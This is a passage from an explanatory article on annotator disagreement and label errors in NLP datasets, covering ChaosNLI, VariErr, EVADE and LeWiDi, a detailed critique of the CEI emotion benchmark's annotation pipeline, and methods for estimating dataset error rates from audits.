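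Most pairs had only one group, but about 20% had a second group with more than a fifth of the weight. In one of these, people disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had removed 14 workers whose ratings correlated poorly with everyone else's. This filter can discard honest dissenters, so the true share of split pairs may be somewhat higher.

In a further experiment, raters disagreed more when they saw more context. The variance of their ratings was 0.34 for two words, 0.41 for two sentences containing those words, and 0.56 for a full paragraph followed by a sentence. Longer texts may have tired the raters, but tiredness should scatter ratings at random, and the evidence for separate groups also grew between words and sentences. Paragraphs added little to that evidence.

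Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions*, collected 100 labels per item for a dataset called ChaosNLI. Most of the items came from two older datasets, SNLI and MNLI, where annotators had split 3–2 on them. Two of these items show why five votes are not enough.

| First sentence, shortened | Second sentence, shortened | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
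| At sunrise, a person glides with a huge parachute | The person is falling to safety | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 50 entailment, 50 neutral |
| A woman on a bench is wearing headphones | A woman is listening to music | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 7 entailment, 93 neutral |

With 100 labels per item, people were evenly divided on the parachute example but nearly agreed on the headphones example, where the original majority label did not match the prevailing view. The majority label changed for 25% of the re-annotated SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. These rates are high because Nie and colleagues chose items with close votes. The changed items made up about 4% and 5% of the full sets from which they were drawn.

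### Noise, missing rules and double meanings

Adding annotators does not remove noise, however. Nie and colleagues screened their workers with five easy questions and a training phase, then used gold questions for about one item in ten, but accuracy on the gold questions still levelled off at around 92%. If each worker independently has an 8% chance of mislabelling a clear item, 100 workers will give it about eight wrong labels. The seven votes for "entailment" on the headphones item could therefore all be mistakes. At that error rate, a clear item would get 15 or more wrong votes only about 1% of the time, so the even split over the parachute needs another explanation.

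On some tasks, many people get a factual question wrong, so a reproducible split between annotators can come from a common mistake. *NoiseBench* (2024) compared several sets of labels for CoNLL-2003, the collection of names in news reports, with a corrected version. About 5.5% of the original expert labels were wrong, versus 36.6% of the labels that crowd workers had chosen by majority vote. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) reports disagreement over sentences that leave an action unstated, such as "She began the book", which could mean reading it or writing it. The paper attributes this disagreement to workers' difficulty imagining a different scenario, and it rejects using their varied answers as training data because typically only one label was correct.

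Disagreement can also come from a missing instruction. The sentences "A man is eating lunch" and "A man is asleep" contradict each other if they describe the same man at the same moment, but otherwise both could be true. ChaosNLI's instructions did not say which to assume. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) examined 1,000 ChaosNLI items and concluded that this gap explains part of the disagreement. Neither answer is an error under the instructions the workers had, but adding one sentence to those instructions could make most workers agree.

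A project can test whether a text has two meanings by spelling each one out. "The chicken is ready to eat" could be about a meal or a hungry bird. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023), annotators first labelled ambiguous sentence pairs as written, with a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.12. They then judged whether various rewordings were plausible interpretations, and finally labelled the pairs again with the meaning made explicit, which raised kappa to 0.67. On average, 93.7% of annotators accepted every true interpretation of a sentence, so most of them could see both meanings and had disagreed because the form allowed only one answer. Disagreement that remains after rewording is more likely to be a real difference of judgment, though it still includes careless mistakes.

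### VariErr's two rounds

These methods explain disagreement across a dataset, but a project also has to decide whether a particular label is wrong. Weber-Genzel and colleagues designed the VariErr dataset for this purpose. They gave 500 items from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI to four annotators (three master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers).

In the first round, four annotators each chose one or more labels for each item and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label, producing 1,933 label-explanation pairs. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the pairs for each item, including their own, with names removed. Each judged whether every explanation made sense for its label, which gave 7,732 judgments. A label counts as an error if none of the people who chose it judged that their own explanation made sense.

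One item shows how much this definition matters. In its first sentence, a newspaper's price for preprints could be "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece". Its second sentence is "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5."

| Label | Chosen by | Explanation, shortened | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Annotator 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 4 | Five dollars for a newspaper | no | no | no | no |
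| Neutral | 1 | Only the low end of the price is mentioned | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Neutral | 3 | The maximum price is not given | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Contradiction | 2 | The text has 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | no | no | yes | yes |

Everyone rejected "entailment", including the annotator who had chosen it, so it was an error. "Contradiction" is harder to classify. Annotator 2 withdrew it, which makes it an error under VariErr's definition, but two of the three other annotators accepted it, so it would be a legitimate label if the decision went by their majority vote.

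The withdrawal seems right, since "as low as" allows higher prices. The two colleagues may have accepted the explanation because they could follow its reasoning, even though annotator 3 had chosen "neutral". But authors are not always the better judges. Of the 153 explanations for "neutral" that failed one of the two tests, 92 had their authors' support but were rejected by colleagues. Overall, authors stood by 1,712 of the 1,933 explanations, while a majority of colleagues accepted 1,601.

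VariErr's annotators gave 878 labels, counting each label once per item, and then withdrew 129 of them (14.7%). The remaining 749 labels average 1.5 per item, so a good deal of disagreement remains even after VariErr's many errors are removed.

Krippendorff's alpha, in a version that gives partial credit when two people choose overlapping sets of labels, was 0.35 after the first round. Counting only the labels that their own annotators stood by raised it to 0.50, and counting only those that colleagues supported raised it to 0.69. Part of this rise is automatic. In the newspaper example, removing the two withdrawn labels leaves two matching votes for "neutral". Agreement on that item would have risen even if the withdrawals had been mistaken, so the increase does not prove that the procedure found the right errors.

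### How much depends on the judge

Chew and colleagues used VariErr to test whether annotators' withdrawals of their own labels depend more on the item or on the annotator. In their statistical model, withdrawal rates varied widely between annotators but hardly at all between items. A typical annotator would withdraw about 7% of their labels, compared with about 21% for someone one standard deviation more self-critical and about 2% for someone one standard deviation less so. Whether a label counts as an error can therefore depend heavily on who chose it.

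Annotators were also somewhat less likely to withdraw a label on an ambiguous item, although labels on these items were much more likely to differ from the consensus. This fits the idea that annotators had coherent reasons for those answers. However, Chew and colleagues had identified the ambiguous items partly from the annotations, so some of the link between ambiguity and disagreement with the consensus comes from how they identified the items.

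Their more general test asks whether annotators behave as if they share one truth. It models the chance that a judge approves an author's label:

log-odds of approval = base rate + author + judge + item + author–judge pair

If annotators share one truth, most of the variation should come from the items, because some items are harder for everyone. If annotators instead hold several stable views, some judges should consistently approve certain authors' labels more than others'. In VariErr, the standard deviations were 1.08 for judges, 0.97 for items, 0.48 for author–judge pairs and 0.13 for authors.

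Chew and colleagues conclude that VariErr fits several individual truths better than a single shared one, but the figures seem to support a weaker conclusion. The largest component, the difference between judges, measures how readily each person approves labels in general. A typical judge would approve about 91% of labels and a judge one standard deviation stricter about 76%, but a stricter judge does not necessarily read the text differently. The pair component is better evidence of differing views, but it is smaller and comes from only four people. Chew and colleagues also acknowledge that two annotators could approve each other's labels because they use the same shortcut.

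The test is still useful for planning. Clearer texts and instructions should help if most of the variation comes from items. If much of it comes from judges, a project that copies VariErr's method should measure each judge's strictness before treating withdrawals as errors.

### Finding these errors automatically

Ordinary error detectors look for labels to which a model assigns low probability, and a legitimate minority label can be as improbable as a mistake. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether detectors could distinguish the two by having each one rank the 878 labels from most to least suspicious.

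| Ranking method | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7% |
| Low confidence during training | 22.8% |
| GPT-4's ratings of the explanations | 31.3% |
| Fewest votes among ChaosNLI's 100 crowd workers | 32.5% |
| Fewest votes among VariErr's four annotators | 40.8% |
| Least approval from colleagues in the second round | 46.5% |
| Fewest votes in VariErr, with ties broken by low confidence during training | 50.4% |

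The method in the last row combines two weak signals and does better than the colleagues' judgments, without a second round. A label that only one of four people chose is suspicious, and more so if a model gives it a low probability even while training on it. Four trained annotators gave better evidence than 100 crowd workers, but the comparison favours the trained annotators because they also decided which labels were errors.

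The comparison between GPT-4 and the training-based detector is also uneven, because only GPT-4 saw the explanations. The results date from 2024, and today's models are far more capable. Even the best method here produces many false alarms. Of the 100 labels that colleagues approved least, 47 were errors, and most of the others were legitimate labels on items with more than one valid answer. Automatically deleting these labels would therefore also remove the legitimate variation that VariErr is meant to preserve.

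### Replacing the annotators with language models

VariErr's method is labour-intensive, at roughly 20 minutes per item. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) used language models for both rounds. A model writes every explanation it can find for each label, then gives each explanation a validity score from 0 to 1. If all the explanations for a label score below a threshold, the label counts as an error.

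Of the four open models they tested, all from the Llama and Qwen families, three wrote explanations for all three labels on every item, while people had used an average of 1.76 labels per item. Plausible labels therefore had to be separated from implausible ones mostly in the second round. The best result came from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that was given all four models' explanations when scoring its own. Its average precision in finding VariErr's errors was 26.8%, higher than the training-based detector's but lower than that of GPT-4, which had judged explanations written by people.

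Zuo and colleagues also trained small models on different versions of the labels and tested how well the models predicted the answers ChaosNLI's 100 workers gave on other items. The table shows the results for one of these models, BERT. F1 measures how well BERT predicts the most common label. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far its predicted distribution is from the workers' answers, so lower is better.

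| Labels used for training | F1 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| All labels from VariErr's first round | 0.58 | 0.170 |
| The same, without the withdrawn labels | 0.55 | 0.251 |
| All three labels on every item, equally weighted | 0.45 | 0.118 |
| Labels that the 70-billion-parameter Llama model kept | 0.62 | 0.072 |

Removing the errors that people had found made the predictions worse, but this does not necessarily mean that the withdrawn labels were legitimate. In the third row, every label has equal weight on every item, which teaches the model nothing about the individual texts, yet the KL divergence was lower than with the human labels. ChaosNLI consists largely of items on which people disagree, so a model that spreads probability across the labels does well. Removing labels concentrates the training data on fewer labels per item and can raise the divergence even if every removed label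 was wrong. The crowd's answers also contain mistakes, and a model scores better for predicting those too.

The Llama model's labels did better on both measures, so they seem to contain useful information about how people answer. This makes EVADE promising for predicting a crowd's answers, but it doesn't show that the method can identify which answers are valid. Zuo and colleagues also warn that language models may reproduce social biases and exclude minority views, and they suggest keeping low-scoring labels for further review.

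*Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which studies arguments that leave a premise unstated, looks for errors by considering whether a vote is unusual for the person who cast it. Suppose one annotator calls nearly every insult offensive and another calls almost none offensive. If the strict annotator marks a crude insult as harmless, that vote is more likely to be a slip than the same vote from the lenient one. This approach doesn't penalise people for differing from the majority, but it needs many annotations per person. An unusual vote may also mean that the annotator noticed something unusual in the text.

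*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) separates language models' labelling errors into those specific to a model and those caused by ambiguity in the task. More advanced models made fewer model-specific errors, but the share caused by the task changed by less than 1% on all four tasks tested. Better prompts also had little effect on that share. When a mismatch with the gold label persists through such improvements, it makes sense to reread the item and the guidelines before attributing the mismatch to the model.

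### Choosing what to keep

A project can enforce one guideline, keep every view, or remove errors and keep the remaining variation. Röttger and colleagues call enforcing a guideline prescriptive annotation and recording people's views descriptive annotation.

With a prescriptive guideline, disagreement means that either someone applied the rule wrongly or the rule was inadequate, and the project can fix both. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment with hateful posts, Fleiss' kappa was 0.78 when annotators followed detailed guidelines and 0.20 when they judged by personal feeling. A written rule also makes the project's position visible, so outsiders can challenge it. But someone has to choose which view becomes the rule, and the people it affects may have had no say. Guidelines also never cover every case, so annotators will still have to use some personal judgment.

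Keeping every view is often called perspectivism. It suits projects that study what people believe, and it can reveal patterns that a single label chosen by majority vote could hide. For example, Röttger and colleagues cite research in which people from eight countries differed widely over how harmful sexually explicit language was, but all considered support for mass murder very harmful. They also cite a study in which LGBTQ+ people and young adults were more likely to rate comments as toxic.

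But a set of labels represents a population only if the annotators do. One dataset that Röttger and colleagues mention has judgments from 641 people, but on just 15 texts. With only four annotators per item, a view that 30% of people hold will be missing from 24% of the items where it applies. Descriptive annotation also has no rule for recognising mistakes, so projects that use it still need gold questions on clear items, repeated items and other checks that do not depend on agreement between annotators.

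Removing errors while keeping other variation, as VariErr does, avoids treating every label as equally valid. This seems to work best when a text can have more than one reading but some answers are plainly mistaken, as in natural language inference. It costs more than the other policies, and its results depend on how strict the judges are. Explanations also work better for some judgments than others. An annotator can point to the words that make a price "neutral", but may struggle to explain why a joke is funny.

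A project can handle disagreement differently for different parts of a label. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of video annotation, measures disagreement about when an event starts separately from disagreement about what the event is. Small differences in timing may be arbitrary, and a project loses little by reducing them with a rule or a suggested time. But if a suggestion increases agreement about what happened, it may have replaced annotators' own interpretations.

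Röttger and colleagues recommend choosing between the prescriptive and descriptive approaches before annotation begins, because data collected without that choice neither represent a range of beliefs nor apply one belief consistently. When in doubt, it is safer to keep the individual labels and mark the withdrawn ones.

### Scoring models against soft labels

If a dataset keeps several valid labels, scoring a model only on whether it picks the most common one ignores much of the information in those labels. Nie and colleagues found that the leading models of 2020 were almost perfect on items with high agreement but barely better than random guessing on items with low agreement. When an item divides people evenly, the label counted as correct is close to random, so a low score on such items doesn't necessarily mean the model misunderstood the text.

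The usual alternative is to compare the model's predicted probabilities with a soft label. A simple measure is the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences for each label:

distance = Σ |predicted share − human share|

It is 0 for a perfect match and 2 if the two distributions do not overlap. Suppose a model gives the newspaper item a 5% probability of entailment, 70% of neutral and 25% of contradiction. The model's score depends on how the project treated the annotations.

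| Labels kept | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.40 |
| Labels their authors stood by | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.60 |
| Labels most colleagues accepted | 0% | 67% | 33% | 0.17 |

The model would be correct under all three policies if only its top answer counted. Its scores against the soft labels vary widely because the 25% it assigns to contradiction is sensible caution under some policies and a mistake under others.

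For ordered ratings, the Manhattan distance ignores how far apart two ratings are, as does an agreement coefficient that gives no credit for near misses. In a dataset of sarcasm ratings from 1 to 6, four people rated the reply "hi" to a greeting. Two gave it a 1, one a 2 and one a 3, so the rating of 3 has a probability of 0.25. If a model moves that 0.25 from 3 to 2, the Manhattan distance is 0.5, the same as if the model moves it from 3 to 6. The Wasserstein distance counts how far the probability has to move, so it is 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 in the first case and 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 in the second.

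Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, used both measures in a competition called Learning with Disagreements. Three of its four datasets covered sarcasm, irony and paraphrases, and the fourth was the first round of VariErr. Fifteen teams took part. In one task, systems predicted each item's soft label, and in the other, they predicted the label each annotator would choose. The table compares the best system on two of the datasets with a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer. The distances are Manhattan distances, adapted for VariErr because its annotators could choose several labels.

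| Dataset | Annotators | Soft-label distance, best system | Soft-label distance, baseline | Errors on individual labels, best system | Errors on individual labels, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 506 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 28.9% | 31.6% |
| VariErr, first round | 4 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 12.4% | 34.5% |

The best system on irony hardly improved on the baseline in predicting individual annotators' labels. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of annotators made this harder. In VariErr, the same four people labelled every item, so the systems could learn their habits. The leading systems there also used the annotators' written explanations, and a sentence such as the one about 5 or 6 cents can almost reveal the label.

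The three highest-ranked systems overall derived soft labels from predictions of individual annotators' answers. The overall winner benefited greatly from examples of how a person had labelled other items, while facts such as age and gender made almost no difference. Another team did benefit from demographic information, especially nationality and ethnicity. All the annotators in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show whether a system could predict a new annotator's answers.

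The competition also scored systems against labels that annotators had later withdrawn, because it used only VariErr's first round. On the newspaper item, a system had to predict that one annotator in four would choose "entailment", although all four eventually rejected that label. This scoring is reasonable for testing whether systems can predict what people will say on a first reading, but it rewards reproducing mistakes if the aim is to measure whether a model recognises the valid interpretations of a text. Researchers who have both rounds can score systems with and without the withdrawn labels. If the ranking changes, the winner's advantage may come from predicting annotators' mistakes.

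## The CEI benchmark's four-stage pipeline examined

CEI's pipeline is one of the few that outsiders can check closely, because Chun and colleagues published their rules and every annotator's labels. The benchmark contains 300 invented scenes of indirect speech, 60 each of sarcasm, mixed signals, strategic politeness, passive aggression and deflection. Fifteen students at Kenyon College in Ohio labelled them as a graded assignment. Each student labelled all 60 scenes of one type, so every scene has three annotations.

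For each scene, the student chose one of eight emotions and rated on seven-point scales how pleasant, energetic and in control the speaker felt. The student also gave a confidence rating and wrote an explanation of two to four sentences. The median time per scene was about a minute.

| Stage | Rule | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Schema validation | Reject records with missing fields or values that are not permitted | No count given |
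| Statistical checks | Flag one emotion on over 80% of scenes, times under 3 or over 600 seconds or with a modified z-score beyond 2.5, and emotions that contradict the pleasantness rating | 2.6% of annotations flagged, nobody excluded |
| Agreement | Calculate Fleiss' kappa, and flag three-way splits and widely differing ratings | Kappa of 0.06 to 0.25 by type, 0.21 overall |
| Adjudication | One reviewer reads the flagged scenes | 47 scenes reviewed |

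### Checks on records and annotators

The schema check covered the annotations as they came in, but the released files have faults of the same kind. Each type of scene has its own numbering, so five scenes share the identifier 21. Two mixed-signals scenes have no gold label in their annotation file.

Some of the published averages are also wrong. In one sarcasm scene, the annotators rated the speaker's energy as "very calm", "slightly excited" and "slightly excited". On a scale from −1 to 1, these ratings average −0.11, but the published figure is −1.00. The conversion from labels to numbers seems to have skipped "slightly excited" and "slightly calm", and it left the average blank when all three annotators chose either of these labels. Recalculating a few averages by hand before release would have revealed the problem.

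The statistical checks flagged about 23 of the 900 annotations, and no more than three from any one student. This is good evidence that nobody clicked at random. Someone choosing at random would break the contradiction rule on about 18% of scenes (5/8 × 2/7), or about 11 out of 60, assuming the rule covers joy with either of the two most unpleasant ratings, and fear, sadness, anger or disgust with either of the two most pleasant.

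The timing rules are weaker. Nobody could read a scene, answer five questions and write an explanation in three seconds, so the three-second minimum catches little except technical faults. The modified z-score may not catch rushed answers either. If the median time is 60 seconds and the median absolute deviation is 20, an instant answer scores 0.6745 × (0 − 60) / 20 = −2.0, which is within the limit of 2.5, and a student who spent ten seconds on a scene would pass both rules.

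### Agreement by type of scene

Kappa was highest for sarcasm, at 0.25, and lowest for deflection, at 0.06. The 95% interval for deflection runs from −0.02 to 0.14, so agreement on those scenes may have been no better than chance. Chun and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the nature of deflection, in which the speaker tries to hide an emotion.

That may be true, but the design cannot show it, because a different group of three students labelled each type. The students who labelled deflection may have applied standards less similar to one another's than those who labelled sarcasm. Chun and colleagues argue that keeping the same three people for a whole type makes the types comparable. It makes each kappa easier to interpret, but any difference between types could be a difference between groups.

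### Which scenes the adjudicator reviewed

The project's rules require the adjudicator to review every three-way split. There were 94 of these, so she should have reviewed at least 94 scenes, but Chun and colleagues report 47 and also mention adjudication notes on 72. Forty-seven is exactly half of 94, which may be a coincidence or a counting mistake.

The number of scenes flagged for differing ratings is also unclear. The threshold is a range of more than 1.5 "on the 7-point scale", but the project converted the ratings to run from −1 to 1. To be flagged, a scene would need ratings at least two steps apart if the threshold applied to the original scale, or at least five if it applied to the converted one.

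The released notes do not explain the discrepancy. In the mixed-signals file, 24 scenes have notes: 12 three-way splits, 11 two-to-one votes and one unanimous scene which, according to its note, should not have been marked. Another eight three-way splits in that file have no note. The sarcasm file has 16 three-way splits and no notes. The notes are therefore not a record of which scenes the adjudicator reviewed.

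When two annotators agreed, their label became the gold label even if the adjudicator disagreed. On one scene she wrote, "I disagree with the gold standard but I followed the majority." On another, she noted that the dissenting annotator had misread the situation. She could leave useful comments on these scenes but could not correct a mistake that two annotators shared.

In 15 of the 16 three-way splits in the sarcasm file, the gold label is the answer of the annotator listed first. In the mixed-signals file, this is true of only 7 of the 18 three-way splits that have a gold label. The first sarcasm annotator has the same first name as the adjudicator and was probably the same person, so she may have preferred her own readings. But a program that broke ties by taking the first label would have produced almost the same labels. Two scenes in the mixed-signals file have no gold label, but in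 the combined release one of them has the first annotator's answer as its gold label, which suggests that such a program existed.

Whatever the cause, it also affects the top annotator's score. Chun and colleagues report that their highest-scoring annotator matched the gold label on 81.7% of scenes, and see this as evidence that the task is hard even for the best annotator. The released labels show that she was the first sarcasm annotator. On the 44 sarcasm scenes with a majority label, she matched the gold label 34 times, while another sarcasm annotator matched it 35 times. Her lead came entirely from the three-way splits, where the gold label nearly always matched hers.

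### Comparing people with models

Chun and colleagues report that annotators matched the gold label 61% of the time. This overstates how well the annotators did, because their own votes helped decide the gold label. Readers can calculate both this figure and how often two annotators matched each other from the number of scenes with each voting pattern.

| Vote | Scenes | Annotations that match the gold label | Pairs of annotators who match |
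|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 43 | 129 of 129 | 129 of 129 |
| Two to one | 163 | 326 of 489 | 163 of 489 |
| Three-way split | 94 | 94 of 282 | 0 of 282 |
| Total | 300 | 549 of 900 (61.0%) | 292 of 900 (32.4%) |

Even in a three-way split, one annotator always matches the gold label if the adjudicator picks one of the three answers. Three people choosing at random among eight emotions would match a gold label made this way 45% of the time, but each other only 12.5% of the time.

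Chun and colleagues use a different figure to compare people with language models, a "human majority agreement" of 54%. This is the share of scenes with a two-to-one vote (163 of 300), so it does not measure accuracy. Because it excludes unanimous scenes, it would have been zero if the annotators had agreed on every scene.

The best of the seven models scored 25.0%, with a 95% interval from 20% to 30%. A fair comparison would test the models against a person whose vote had not influenced the gold labels. That person would probably score slightly above 32.4%, since a majority label is more predictable than one annotator's choice. But even when two of the original annotators agreed, the third chose the same label only 44% of the time (129 of 292). People would probably still beat the models, but by much less than the 29 percentage points reported in the paper.

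The models' scores also need a better baseline than random guessing. Surprise is the gold label for 23% of scenes, so a program that always answered "surprise" would be right more often than six of the seven models. But the models were not just guessing. Their macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the eight emotions, was between 0.12 and 0.23, compared with about 0.05 for the program.

Formatting also lowered some scores, because the scoring program counted answers it could not read as wrong. With the basic prompt, the program could not read 27.7% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The model scored 18.7% overall but was right on about 26% of the readable answers. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, all its answers were readable and it scored 24.3%.

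On the dataset's web page, Chun and colleagues report a best score of 25.7%, from Phi-4, which is not among the paper's seven models. All these models are well behind today's best, so the results are a poor guide to what AI can do now.

### Whether the disagreement is meaningful

Chun and colleagues argue that the low agreement comes from scenes with several valid readings, not from noise. One of their arguments uses Plutchik's wheel, which arranges the eight emotions in a circle with related ones side by side. If annotators had understood the scenes but drawn the boundaries between emotions differently, they should have confused neighbouring emotions more often than others.

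Of the 608 disagreements, 191 (31.4%) were between neighbouring emotions. Each emotion has two neighbours among the seven others, so chance would give 28.6%. The difference is about 1.5 standard errors, less than the 1.96 that researchers usually require. Even this overstates the evidence, because several disagreements can come from the same scene and are not independent. The most common confusion, between anger and surprise, was not between neighbours. For passive aggression, the share of neighbours was 17.5%, well below chance.

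Chun and colleagues also write that random disagreement would not produce the pattern in the pleasantness ratings. In 38 of the 94 three-way splits, all three ratings were on the same side of the scale or all were neutral. But 34 of the 38 were all negative, and independent ratings would produce about that many if 71% of ratings were negative (0.71³ × 94 ≈ 34). A high share of negative ratings is likely in a dataset full of criticism, broken promises and awkward dates.

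The released sarcasm and mixed-signals files contain 36 scenes with three-way splits, and 68 of the 108 pleasantness ratings for those scenes are negative. If the ratings were independent, all three would be negative in about nine scenes, but the actual number is 13. The annotators may therefore have shared some sense of how unpleasant these scenes were, though 36 scenes provide only weak evidence.

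The guidelines may also have increased this agreement, because they required annotators to choose the more negative emotion when two seemed equally strong. This is a sensible way to make labels consistent, but it makes agreement on negative emotions weaker evidence of how people naturally read the scenes. The rule also conflicts with the project's aim of recording different readings, because an annotator who found joy and sadness equally strong had to report only sadness.

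The pleasantness ratings for the whole dataset are better evidence of a shared understanding, with an intraclass correlation of 0.40. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of three such ratings would have a reliability of about 0.67. This is still modest, but it suggests that a scene's average pleasantness rating is a more dependable target for models than its gold emotion.

### Whose emotion the students labelled

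The task was to label the speaker's emotion. Chun and colleagues acknowledge that an introductory overview referred to the "listener" instead, but they think the detailed guidelines, which the students had open while they worked, probably prevented most confusion. Those guidelines were also somewhat inconsistent, since they defined trust as "acceptance, confidence in the speaker", which describes how a listener might feel.

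The labels suggest that the confusion was widespread. In each of these scenes, all three students chose the same emotion.

| Scene | What the speaker says | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A waiter has spilled coffee over a customer's new laptop, and the customer speaks | "I hope you're not expecting another tip for that." | fear |
| A mother has cleaned up her 13-year-old's messy desk again | "This is the absolute last time I'm cleaning up after you." | fear |
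| A father holds up his son's jacket, which he found in the car someone took without asking | "You got a jacket just like mine!" | anger |
| Someone finds that a younger sibling has taken the better hotel bed | "Wow, how thoughtful." | joy |

The customer is probably angry, and the waiter has reason to be afraid. Similarly, the child would be afraid of the mother, the father would be angry with the son, and the sibling would be happy with the bed. In the laptop scene, two students rated the person as "very controlled" by the situation, which fits the waiter much better than the customer.

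Other cases are similar. Eight mixed-signals scenes have unanimous labels, and in six of them a manager, senior colleague or parent criticises or disappoints someone, yet the label is fear or sadness. The adjudicator seems to have thought about listeners too. In one scene, an aunt who keeps cancelling plans invites her niece to visit. One student chose anticipation, and the adjudicator defended this answer in a note, saying that the niece might be excited.

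The confusion may also explain the scene with the siblings. The student who chose joy may have heard no sarcasm in the offer to make dinner and answered for the sibling who was told to go out and have fun. If so, joy is a reasonable answer for that sibling, but the label is still an annotation error under the written task.

No later stage of the pipeline could reliably catch this mistake. A student who labels the listener instead of the speaker still chooses a permitted label and takes a normal amount of time, and the label fits the pleasantness rating if the student rated the listener there too. When all three students label the listener, kappa rises and the scene skips adjudication. When only some of them do, the result looks like legitimate disagreement about the speaker.

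A practice round could have exposed the problem before the main annotation. The students had two 20-minute training sessions, written guidelines and a live demonstration, but they never labelled practice scenes and compared their answers. Chun and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest that the written explanations partly made up for it, because thoughtful explanations showed that students understood the task. But a student who misunderstood the task could still write a thoughtful explanation of how the waiter feels.

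The mistake also affects the models' scores, because the models were prompted to name the speaker's emotion. A model that answers "anger" for the customer with the ruined laptop is marked wrong. This could help explain why the models did worst on sarcasm, averaging 15.2%, although the students agreed most on those scenes. Chun and colleagues interpret the contrast as a sign that models miss cues that people notice. They also report that models overpredict anger and sadness, but some of those answers may have been correct for the speaker.

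### What a repeat study should add

Chun and colleagues deserve credit for releasing the individual labels and advising researchers to use them instead of relying only on the majority vote. With only the gold labels, nobody outside the project could have calculated the 32.4% agreement between annotators or noticed the pattern in the sarcasm splits. The paper cites Passonneau and Carpenter for the idea that adjudication should preserve legitimate disagreement, but they used Dawid–Skene, which estimates one correct label per item. The CEI adjudicator also chose a single emotion for each scene, so only the released individual labels preserve the disagreement.

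A repeat study should ask separately how the speaker and the listener feel, and begin with practice scenes that the annotators discuss. It should also have each annotator label every type of scene. If each of 15 annotators labelled 12 scenes of each type, the project would still collect 900 annotations, with three per scene, but differences between types would no longer depend on which three people labelled each type. Chun and colleagues also want annotators from more varied backgrounds, since all of theirs were undergraduates at one college.

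Three labels per scene are too few to distinguish a minority reading from a mistake. The project could collect 20 or more labels for a subset of scenes and show each annotator a few scenes again some weeks later. If people repeat their answers but differ from one another, their disagreement is more likely to reflect stable views. A second round like VariErr's would also take relatively little work, because the annotators could judge one another's existing 900 explanations without writing new ones. The original team would have to run this round, because the explanations are not public, to protect the students' privacy.

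During adjudication, a second reviewer should label the three-way splits without seeing the existing answers. The project should record which scenes each reviewer read and how it broke any remaining ties. Both reviewers should also read a sample of the unanimous scenes.

The most urgent test would be to have new annotators label the 43 unanimous scenes twice, once for the speaker's emotion and once for the listener's. If the published labels match the listener's emotion more often than the speaker's, the benchmark needs new gold labels before anyone uses it to compare models.

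## Errors that remain in published datasets

Published datasets other than CEI also contain wrong labels. The basic way to estimate how many a dataset contains is to audit a random sample of its final labels. The estimate is often less precise than it looks, and it depends heavily on what the auditors count as an error.

### Estimating the error rate from a sample

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 random items from a dataset and finds five wrong labels. The estimated error rate is 5%, but another 100 items might contain two wrong labels or nine. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%. A sample of 100 would contain five or fewer errors only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were at the upper end, and five or more only 2.5% of the time if it were at the lower end.

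| Items checked | Wrong labels found | 95% interval for the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2% to 11% |
| 200 | 10 | 2% to 9% |
| 500 | 25 | 3% to 7% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 4% to 6% |

Klie and colleagues surveyed dataset papers and found that half of the samples checked for errors contained 200 items or fewer. No project gave a statistical reason for its sample size, and many seem to have picked a round number. Klie and colleagues recommend checking at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller, and publishing a confidence interval with the estimated error rate.

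A sample with no errors does not show that the dataset has none. The highest error rate that would still produce a clean sample of n items 5% of the time is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 items, this is about 6%. Dividing 3 by the number of items gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember.

The formula assumes that errors are independent. *VeRA* (2026) describes a system that generates new versions of competition mathematics problems. Experts checked 209 of these versions and found no errors, so the upper limit on the error rate is 1.4%. But versions of the same problem share a program that calculates the answer, and a bug in that program could make all of them wrong. Counting each of the 149 original problems once raises the limit to 2.0%. Errors in a text dataset are also not independent if one annotator labelled many of the sampled items and misunderstood a rule.

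Reviewers also make mistakes, and a larger sample does not remove them. Suppose a reviewer notices 90% of wrong labels but also disputes 2% of correct ones. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the reviewer will report 6.4% (0.9 × 5% + 0.02 × 95%). If only 1% are wrong, the reviewer will report 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the disputed labels will be correct. Having a second person check the disputed items is therefore more important in cleaner datasets.

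*MisleadQA* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether misleading passages confuse language models, documents its audit unusually well. The researchers fixed a sample of 150 items before the audit began, so nobody could replace an inconvenient item. Two people independently checked each item by answering three yes/no questions, including whether the supporting passage clearly backed the gold answer. Both answered yes to all three questions for 149 items. If the remaining item is an error, the 95% confidence interval for the dataset's error rate runs from almost zero to 3.7%. The auditors belonged to the research group and could see the gold answer, which may have made them more inclined to accept it.

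### Two older datasets

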